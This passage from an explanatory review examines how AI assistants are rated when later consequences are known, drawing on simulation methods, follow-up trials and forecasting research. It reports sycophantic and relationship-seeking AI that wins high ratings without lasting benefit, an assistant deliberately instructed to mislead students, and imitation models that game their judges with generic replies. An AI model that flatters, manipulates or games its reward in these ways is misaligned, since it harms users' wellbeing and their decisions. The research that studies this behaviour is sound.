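Partial hindsight has a similar gap when the shopper buys nothing. If a chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K, the shopper leaves and never learns that option C would have been ideal. Partial hindsight therefore penalises bad purchases much more reliably than missed good ones, which could teach a chatbot to be too cautious. The human study doesn't show that this happened. Roughly 45% of the people using the chatbot trained with hindsight bought nothing, but that was the right choice wherever no suitable product existed, and the researchers found no false claims by that chatbot. With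 oracle hindsight, the evaluator would catch both kinds of omission, but someone has to supply the missing facts. That is easy when the options are three dishwashers and much harder when they are all the jobs a user might have taken.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Other researchers use simulation to predict what the user will say next. These methods mostly stop when the conversation ends, whereas Liang and colleagues' theory sums utility from that point on.

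An early example, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), deals with ambiguous requests. Several annotators each give the answer they expect. The method then simulates how the conversation would continue for each annotator and scores a response by the share who end up with their expected answer. Suppose three of five annotators think a question about "the last World Cup" means men's football, and two think it means women's. Answering about the men's tournament satisfies three of them. Asking "Men's or women's?" could satisfy all five, though it looks less helpful at first. If a question and a direct answer score the same, the method favours the direct answer so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

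Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. Their reward for a response $m$ is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is one way it could continue, and $g$ is the user's goal. A language model plays the user and generates several continuations. $R^*$ scores each complete conversation, and the reward is the average score. Each score combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

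Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on editing documents, programming and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They compared their best-known variant with the untrained model, prompted to ask questions when useful. Task performance rose by an average of 18.5%, but from a low base. The model passed 13.0% of programming tests, up from 11.0%, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Its score for similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The largest gains were in interactivity, which a language model rated. Those gains are less surprising because the training reward included a similar rating.

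One experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of looking ahead more cleanly than the RLHS experiments do. They trained one document-editing model on an immediate reward, with no simulated future, and others on the same reward components with one, two or three further simulated turns of conversation. Looking ahead improved task performance, efficiency and interactivity. The evaluator had no extra table of facts in this comparison, so the benefit came from seeing how the conversation continued.

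In a separate study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the new model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used conventionally trained models. They still rated their satisfaction immediately, and nobody followed up on what happened to the documents. Immediate ratings may be good enough for writing, since an author can usually tell whether a draft says what they wanted.

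The response has to influence the simulation in this method, because the simulated user replies to it. Wu and colleagues limit the risk of flattery by comparing the final result with a reference answer, such as the correct solution to a math problem. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) relies more on the simulated user, which also supplies the reward. Assistants trained this way met more items on a checklist of requirements than those trained with a separate judge, and their training took much less computation. But the simulated user gives its reward after every turn, so the reward is closer to an immediate rating than to a hindsight rating.

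### Choosing and trusting the simulated outcome

A simulation can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict how users will react to content, including their comments and star ratings, and uses the predictions as rewards for a recommendation system. Engagement may be the right outcome to simulate for a company that wants it, but simulating engagement has the same weakness as counting return visits to ChatGPT.

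*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) comes closer to simulating real harm. It projects the long-term consequences of advice and lets the model revise its response. In one test, the researchers described a situation like the Volkswagen emissions scandal, without the date or any names, and had a decision-maker ask for advice. The model's first response missed the danger, but after the simulation it warned of legal and reputational risks. This shows that a simulation can reveal a consequence the first response overlooked. It is weak evidence of foresight, though, because the researchers chose a single case whose outcome they already knew, and a model may recognise a famous scandal without the names.

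Simulated people can be unreliable too. *OdysSim* (2026) trains models to imitate human behaviour and uses other models to judge the imitation. The judges subtract points for mistakes, so the imitating models can score higher by giving short, generic replies with little to check. A simulated user trained this way might score well for realism and still give a developer almost no information about how a person would respond.

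The problem is especially clear in teaching. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave language models a misconception to act out, then offered feedback that addressed either that misconception or a different one. The simulated students changed their answers about as often in both cases. After any feedback, they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem from scratch. An assistant trained on such students would get as much reward for an irrelevant explanation as for a good one. The simulated café owner could likewise forget her mistaken ideas about rent as soon as the assistant replies, which would make almost any advice look successful.

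## Do ratings change once real consequences are known?

Outside a short experiment like the RLHS human study, real consequences can take days or months to appear, and they are mixed with the effects of everything else in a person's life. To study them, researchers have to follow up with the same people later.

Such studies can produce three results that are easy to confuse. Suppose a user gives an assistant five stars for encouraging her to open a café.

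- She may revise her rating, for example by lowering it to two stars when the café fails.
- The assistant may be popular without bringing any lasting benefit. Its users rate it highly, but a year later they are no better off than users of a less encouraging assistant.
- Ratings may fail to predict outcomes. Users who gave five stars do no better, on average, than users who gave two.

Each of these can happen without the others. An assistant might help half its users and harm the other half equally, so the average user gains nothing. If the people it helped had rated it higher from the start, the ratings would still predict outcomes well.

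### Rating the same conversation twice

Gebreegziabher and colleagues used their browser tool, BITE, to see whether people revised their ratings. Eight people used it for two weeks in their everyday chatbot conversations. When a conversation matched one of the tool's topics, a pop-up prompted them to score it from one to five on qualities such as relevance and trustworthiness. If a related email later appeared in their Gmail, the tool showed them the original exchange and prompted them to score it again.

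The tool recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Many scores changed, mostly for the worse.

| Quality | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Asymmetry index | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.33 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.60 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.74 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −1.00 | .068 |
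| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +1.00 | .083 |

The asymmetry index measures how one-sided the changes were:

$$\text{DAI} = \frac{N_{\text{up}} - N_{\text{down}}}{N_{\text{up}} + N_{\text{down}}}$$

The index for trust is (8 − 32)/40, or −0.60. The index is −1 if every change was downward, 0 if there were as many rises as falls, and +1 if every change was upward. For harmfulness, a rise is bad because it means people came to see the response as more harmful.

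The index leaves out scores that stayed the same, so it can make a change look more widespread than it was. If all 71 second ratings included a trust score, 45% of those scores fell, 11% rose and 44% didn't change. The index also ignores the size of each change. If one clarity score had fallen by one point and the other 70 had stayed the same, the clarity index would have been −1.

### Why people changed their scores

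In interviews, some participants said they had changed their minds after trying the advice. One had followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to understand the confusing parts and was disappointed with the meal. That conversation wasn't among the rated ones, so it illustrates why a rating might change but didn't contribute to the numbers in the table.

Other participants had checked what the chatbot told them. One confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere. The participant's embarrassment was a real consequence, but a rater with an up-to-date copy of the policy could have caught the mistake immediately.

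Further reading could also raise a rating, as when one participant gave higher scores for relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers for a school project. Another said that the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and they became warier of its praise. Being asked for ratings seems to have changed this participant's judgement, regardless of what happened after the conversation.

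### How much can eight people show?

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and trust is the only one in the table with a *p* below .05. They treat their figures as exploratory. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p* below .05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The *p*-values also suggest that the evidence came from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be overwhelming evidence if the changes were independent. But the reported *p* is .068, exactly what the usual approximation for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives when four people's scores all change in the same direction. So the test probably compared each person's average scores, and perhaps only half of the participants changed their clarity scores at all.

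Another problem is that scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise. If a rater first gives a response five out of five and later answers slightly differently for no particular reason, the score can only fall. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often reversed their choices after three days even though they had learned nothing new. To separate this drift from the effect of consequences, researchers would need to have some people rate again when no related event had occurred.

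The email that triggered the second rating was only a rough sign that something had happened. The tool looked for an email on the same topic as the conversation, then divided the number of distinct words found in both texts by the number found in either. It asked for a new rating if the result was above 0.5. A short hotel confirmation would rarely reach that threshold when compared with a long conversation about where to travel, while an email the chatbot had helped write could reach it easily. The tool also missed conversations on phones and anything people did without receiving an email about it.

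Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and shopping, the next largest topic, made up less than 10%. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a homework answer was wrong, but not whether a career change was wise. The study is best read as showing that researchers can collect second ratings in daily life, with tentative early evidence that trust tends to fall.

### Ratings with and without the right answer

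BITE's users learned different things between their two ratings, and some may have learned nothing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled what people found out. They asked students 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then had each student discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

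In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer and was right for about half the students. The first experiment showed 123 students the correct answer after each conversation, while the second never showed it to a different group of 128. All of the students rated the assistant at the end.

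| Measure | Record in first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated reliability (1–7) | Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| | Half right | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| | Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| How often the assistant seemed incorrect (1–7) | Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Half right | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| | Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Students persuaded in the fifth conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
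| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as much less reliable, less persuasive and less likeable. Without feedback, the differences in reliability ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Students did sense that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they gave the same average score to the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. The always-wrong assistant still persuaded almost as many students as the always-right one, so any suspicion they had had little effect on what they did.

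The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the students. In a third experiment, with 420 students, they randomly chose who would get feedback. This time, the final question repeated one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and got feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67%, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

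The ratings in the third experiment mostly followed a similar pattern. With feedback, students again rated the better assistant as more reliable, more likeable and less often incorrect. Without feedback, the assistant's record significantly affected only how persuasive and how deceptive students thought it was. Unlike in the second experiment, it did not significantly affect their estimates of how often the assistant was incorrect. Ratings of reliability therefore reflected the truth whenever people learned it, but it is hard to say which ratings, if any, a developer could trust when people don't.

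Students learned from the feedback that the assistant had been wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, students whose assistant was always wrong rated honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. A user whose café fails may be even less able to tell whether the assistant was careless, flattered her or gave sound advice that turned out badly.

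These experiments are the cleanest evidence here that knowing the result changes how people rate an assistant. But each student rated the assistant only once, after five conversations, so the experiments compare different people and don't show anyone revising a rating. The feedback was also far better than most users get. Jones and colleagues point out that some personal or political questions never get a clear answer.

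### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a trial of advice that has no answer key. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults, each of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

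By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. More than 60% reported acting on advice even when another AI model judged it to be high-stakes. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

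The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters into one score. Right after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 points worse for people who had discussed a problem than for people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. The paper describes the immediate effect as a temporary reduction in one place and a temporary boost in another. Both can be true if everyone felt somewhat better after the conversation but people who had discussed a problem improved less.

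The trial is therefore good evidence that one session of personal advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. It can't show that the advice did nothing, because every participant talked to a chatbot. One conversation may also be too little to change a broad measure of well-being, even if the advice solved a small problem. For example, someone who finally books a dental appointment has benefited, but may score the same on a questionnaire about anxiety.

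The follow-up also included a real hindsight rating, in which people rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. But the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, and the people who acted on advice may have been more motivated to improve their lives. Someone who has lived through a consequence still doesn't know what would have happened without the advice.

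The researchers also tested which immediate ratings predicted whether people would follow the advice. People who said they intended to follow it were much more likely to do so, and people who found it surprising were somewhat more likely. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Those ratings could still be useful, because people who value advice probably also intend to follow it, and the analysis may have attributed the shared effect to intention alone. In a later exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot had flattered them more.

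### When the appeal wears off

A single conversation can't show how people feel about an assistant once they are used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers they could add to the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and try harder to form a relationship, or subtract to make it act colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of the vector.

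After each conversation, people rated the AI from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. A developer who collected ratings only in the first session would have overestimated the lasting preference for relationship-seeking AI by more than a factor of two.

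When asked how helpful the AI was, however, people gave the warm versions no significant lead at any stage, and this hardly changed over the month. In this trial, asking about helpfulness improved the ratings more than waiting would have. But many products collect only a thumbs-up, which a user can give for warmth, helpfulness or both.

The warm versions improved people's mood right after each conversation, but this effect also faded. After the four weeks, they had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. They did make people more attached, with users reporting more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and a stronger wish to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

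Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics with the AI. The emotional group found the AI more engaging at first, but over the month they rated it 4.3 points less helpful on average than the politics group did. They also ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Here the group that fared worse gave lower average helpfulness ratings, even though its early engagement ratings were higher.

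The trial shows that a system can be appealing at first without bringing a lasting benefit. Participants scored a new conversation each day, so it doesn't show them revising earlier ratings. The falling scores may have had little to do with consequences, because jokes and friendly questions also become less charming with repetition.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to the problem with the GPT-4o update. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Everyone with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such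 as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After their conversations, users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood than users of the neutral one and rated the conversations as more helpful. They also felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the same three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI.

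Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends and family against the AI. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but this can't prove the explanation because the researchers didn't control how understood people felt.

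Social satisfaction was one of several outcomes, and the effect on it was small. The researchers had planned to measure it but had labelled it exploratory. The sycophantic AI made no significant difference to how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The study compared two AIs, so it doesn't show that users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied than they would have been without an AI.

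Unlike the participants in the relationship-seeking trial, these people rated the more pleasant AI as more helpful. A developer therefore can't rely on the word "helpful" to separate comfort from usefulness. More specific questions separated them better in two of the team's other studies. In one, 391 people rated the AIs on different kinds of support, and the sycophantic one scored higher for care and validation but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. In the other, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

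In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to consider their own role in a conflict after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI. But in a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and found that one conversation did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. The damage may depend on what the sycophantic AI replaces, since an AI that challenges people could make them more self-critical than they would otherwise be.

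### Approval and regret in ordinary use

Participants in trials know that researchers are watching them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, instead examined ordinary conversations between the public and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or let the AI take decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

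An AI model read the conversations and graded this potential so that the researchers didn't have to see users' messages. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

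Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds of potential. Sharma and colleagues see a possible conflict between what users like in the short term and what is good for them. They also acknowledge that people may want to defer to an AI. A user who asks for the exact wording of a message to an ex-partner may get what they need and never regret it.

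Some users clearly had regrets. The researchers grouped together about 50 instances in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many came back to say things such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition", and several reported arguments, rejection or damage to the relationship. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of the sampled conversations, or about 270 in 1.5 million.

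They consider this a minimum, because they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend over it days later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

Signs that people had taken on false beliefs and acted on them were more common, at 0.048%. Most of these users expressed no regret, because they still held the belief. A person who has cut off a relative over an imagined conspiracy may see the broken relationship as further proof that the AI was right. If asked for a rating a month later, that person would give another thumbs-up. A hindsight rating can correct an early mistake only if the person recognises the outcome as bad and connects it with the advice.

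### Who leaves feedback?

Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the clicks reflect what users think only if those who click resemble those who don't. Differences in who clicks can distort comparisons between kinds of conversation. Suppose that 60% of users are pleased after conversations about software, and 60% are pleased after conversations about relationships. After the software conversations, 2% of users click, whether they are pleased or not, so 60% of the clicks are thumbs-up. After the relationship conversations, pleased users feel grateful and 4% of them click, while only 2% of the others do. As a result, 75% of the clicks are thumbs-up, although users are no more satisfied than they were with the software conversations.

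Something like this could contribute to the high approval that Sharma and colleagues found, since the conversations with the most potential for disempowerment are also the most personal. It could equally make people's preference for these conversations look weaker than it is, if they are embarrassed to leave feedback on intimate matters. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common in their feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they note that a change in who was leaving feedback could explain part of the rise.

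Selection bias is harder to correct when the feedback comes later. Imagine that 1,000 people send a message that an AI wrote for them, and 300 come to regret it. If 2% of those 300 return to complain and 4% of the rest return to say thank you, the developer hears from 6 unhappy users and 28 happy ones, and would estimate the rate of regret at 18% instead of 30%. If 10% of the unhappy users and 2% of the happy ones return, the estimate is 68%. Unless the developer knows how likely each group is to return, it can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

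The randomised trials had much less trouble with this because the researchers asked everyone and most people answered. A developer could do something similar by picking conversations at random and inviting those users to rate them again after a set time. Some would still ignore the invitation, but the developer would at least know how many. Self-selection also weakened the thumbs signal that OpenAI added before its GPT-4o update, because the ratings came only from people who chose to click.

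### Do high ratings predict good outcomes?

Most of the results above don't test whether ratings predict outcomes. To test that, researchers need an early rating and a later outcome from the same person, and they need to compare the outcomes of people who gave high ratings with those of people who gave low ones.

| Study | Early judgement | What the researchers compared it with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
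| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Scores for a conversation | The same person's scores about two days later | People revised ratings, mostly for the worse |
| Jones and colleagues | None; people rated the assistant at the end | The assistant's record of right answers | Ratings followed the record much better with feedback |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ratings of the advice | Whether people followed it | Intention and surprise predicted following; separately, no lasting gain over hobby chats |
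| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings of each day's conversation | Average health after a month | Early appeal without lasting benefit |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ratings after conversations | Average social satisfaction over three weeks | The better-liked AI had slightly worse results |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | An AI model's grading of risk | Users approved of riskier conversations more often |

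In the sycophancy trial, users of the higher-rated AI were less satisfied, but among users of the same AI, those who gave high ratings may still have been more satisfied than those who gave low ones. For example, a user who got a thoughtful answer might both rate it highly and have a better week with friends. If so, each person's rating would contain useful information, but a company that chose between the two AIs by their average ratings would still pick the one with less satisfied users.

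The comparison between AIs is the more worrying of the two for training, because RLHF will spread a style that raises ratings without improving people's lives, even if ratings are otherwise informative. The trials of warmth and sycophancy are evidence that such styles exist, although the measured harm was small and the participants weren't training a model.

The RLHS human study compared immediate ratings with outcomes and found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Jones and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where the ratings from people who never learned the answers were only weakly related to how often the assistant was right.

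The result of the UK advice trial is more encouraging. Of the immediate ratings that Luettgau and colleagues tested, users' intention to follow the advice was by far the strongest predictor of what they later said they had done. It was also the rating most directly about the future. Users can apparently predict their own next step fairly well, which is the first part of a step-by-step forecast. Their intentions don't show whether that step will do them any good, which is harder to predict.

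## How accurate are people's forecasts of consequences, and can they be improved?

A rater who forecasts the consequences of advice has to make several kinds of prediction. In the café example, they must guess whether the user will act on the advice, what will happen if she does, and how she will feel about the result. Psychologists and economists have studied predictions like these for decades, mostly in settings without AI, and people make different mistakes in each kind.

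### How will the user feel?

People can usually predict whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. According to Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005), a review of research on predicting emotions, they are much worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error called the *impact bias*. In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but after a year the two groups were almost equally happy.

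Wilson and Gilbert describe two main causes. One is *focalism*, thinking about the event and forgetting what else will fill the day. Football fans predicted milder reactions to a win or a loss after thinking carefully about what else they would be doing. The other is *immune neglect*, failing to foresee how quickly we explain away bad news. People rejected for a job were less upset ten minutes later if the decision came from one interviewer rather than a panel, because one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. They hadn't expected this difference.

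The rater in the café example scored the loss of the user's savings at −3. If the user would recover faster than the rater imagines, that score overstates how bad she would feel. But the advice to resign would score higher than the market stall only if the loss were milder than −0.9, so the impact bias would have to account for more than two-thirds of the score. She would also still be £20,000 poorer, however she felt.

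Raters can also underestimate a user's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert note that calm people underestimate how they will feel when agitated, so a rater calmly reading about a quarrel may not foresee how angry the user will be when her partner answers back. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a related error, *projection bias*, in which people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A user who longs to run a café may assume that she will still want to in ten years.

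### Are people really so bad at predicting feelings?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that researchers had underestimated how well people predict their feelings. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", and the researchers later ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about the event and the second to be about their life.

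They tested this on students before the 2008 US presidential election. On a nine-point scale, Barack Obama's supporters predicted happiness of about 7.5 if he won, and John McCain's supporters about 3. These predictions were almost the same whether the question was about happiness in general or about the result. After the election, McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, but when asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, they gave almost exactly the answer they had forecast. Predictions correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. (Both figures combine the two camps, so part of the 0.89 simply reflects which candidate people supported.)

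In a follow-up with 200 students, at least three-quarters of those asked the general question said they took it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then combined data from 84 earlier studies, covering 9,870 participants. The table shows how far predicted feelings exceeded actual ones, in standard deviations.

| What people later reported | Straight after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
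| Their feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Their feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed significantly from zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis had left out contrary studies and miscoded some of those it included. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), by Levine, Lench and colleagues, shows that leaving out studies designed to reduce the bias raises the 0.37 to 0.53, and that Wilson and Gilbert's recoding raises the −0.01 to 0.50. Levine and colleagues reject the recoding, and point out that without the studies designed to reduce the bias, general questions after a delay still produce the largest errors.

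They also ran a new experiment in which people read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Others read the article and reported an average of 4.33 straight away, which was not significantly different from the forecast. But another group, who watched a neutral video for two minutes after reading the article, reported an average of 2.93, far below the forecast.

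Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood. This is a problem for raters because advice about a job or a relationship is meant to improve someone's life as a whole. The wording of the question can help. Levine and colleagues asked some students how they would feel about an exam grade, then whether it would affect their overall mood, and finally how happy they would be in general. These students gave more moderate forecasts than students who were asked only the last question. A developer could easily copy this sequence, but most of the research concerns people's forecasts of their own feelings, whereas a contractor has to predict a stranger's.

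### Will the user do what she plans?

Users who rate advice have to predict their own behaviour, and they tend to be too optimistic about it. The *planning fallacy* is the belief that a project will go to plan even though similar projects have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted a date on the assumption that everything would go as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then.

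Buehler and colleagues also asked students how certain they were that they would finish shorter tasks on time.

| Task | Average certainty | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 74% | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 70% | 43% |
| Schoolwork, in a later study | 84% | 44% |

In the later study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of those thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects. *Backward planning*, a later paper, describes the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks.

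These predictions still contained useful information. Students who expected to take longer on their theses tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. If a user is equally optimistic about two pieces of advice, the optimism cancels out when she compares them, but it won't if one plan requires much more effort. For example, if she is choosing between two gym sessions a week and six, she may picture herself attending all six, and will then overrate the more ambitious reply.

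A contractor may instead be too pessimistic. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students who had an hour-long computer assignment to complete within one or two weeks. The students predicted they would take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, but the observers predicted 8.5. Observers thought more about obstacles and past behaviour, yet their forecasts were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students' own, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiring outsiders therefore brings no clear gain in accuracy. Combining the two kinds of forecast might work better, since the midpoint of their averages is 7.0 days, close to the actual 6.8, but the researchers didn't test this.

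### What will the advice do to other people?

Contractors also have to predict how a particular message will affect people they have never met. Economists have studied something similar by asking people to forecast the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) used a dull task in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Nearly 10,000 workers were split among 18 versions of the task, which differed in one paragraph of the instructions. For example, some offered money, while others compared the worker with other people.

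The researchers gave forecasters the results of three versions and asked them to predict the results of the other 15. The average forecast of 208 academic experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, and was more accurate overall than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five experts' forecasts also improved accuracy a lot. Experts with more seniority, more citations or previous work on the topic weren't more accurate.

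Students and online workers predicted how many points people would score less accurately than experts did, but they ranked the versions just as well. DellaVigna and Pope report that an individual's ranking typically had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the correlation rose to 0.83 for experts and 0.95 for online workers.

This is encouraging for RLHF, because a reward model learns from which response a rater prefers. A rater who greatly overestimates how well both the café and the stall would do can still rank them correctly. But the forecasters had a much easier job than someone rating advice. They predicted the average behaviour of about 550 people per version over ten minutes, after seeing three results from the same task. The café rater has to predict what one woman will do over several years, with no earlier results.

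Lay forecasters did less well in a German study. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other adults to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending. Of the people in the experiment who weren't given information about current spending, 77% wanted spending to rise. The professors' average prediction was 65%, and the public's was 47%. The professors, including those who didn't specialise in education, were also better at predicting how this information would change people's answers.

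The members of the public most often said they relied on intuition (57%), while the professors more often described reasoning step by step (48%). Members of the public who reported reasoning this way did better, though still not as well as the professors. This is only weak evidence for asking raters to forecast step by step, because people chose their own method and those who reasoned carefully may have been better forecasters anyway.

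### When raters agree and are still wrong

Averaging works when people make different mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ raters then has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

With ten raters and a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average error is 0.4 + 0.6/10, or 0.46. We can think of each rater's error as having a shared part with a variance of 0.4 and a private part with a variance of 0.6. Averaging shrinks the private part but doesn't change the shared part. The average of ten such raters is therefore about as accurate as the average of two raters whose errors are independent, and even a thousand would leave a variance just above 0.4. Five raters with a correlation of 0.1 would have a lower variance than the thousand, at 0.28.

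A developer should often prefer more varied raters to a larger number of them, because raters who all read the same persuasive reply, and know little else about the subject, will share much of their error. Giving some raters an independent source, or mixing users with outsiders, could reduce that shared error more than hiring another fifty people from the same pool.

High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If a chatbot convinces every rater that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, they will all agree on the wrong answer. Raters who often disagree can still be accurate on average, as the key-pressing forecasts show. If each person's ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth and their errors are independent, two people's rankings will have a correlation of only about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), but the average of many such rankings could be excellent. Developers who drop raters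 for disagreeing with the majority may be losing the independent errors that make averaging useful.

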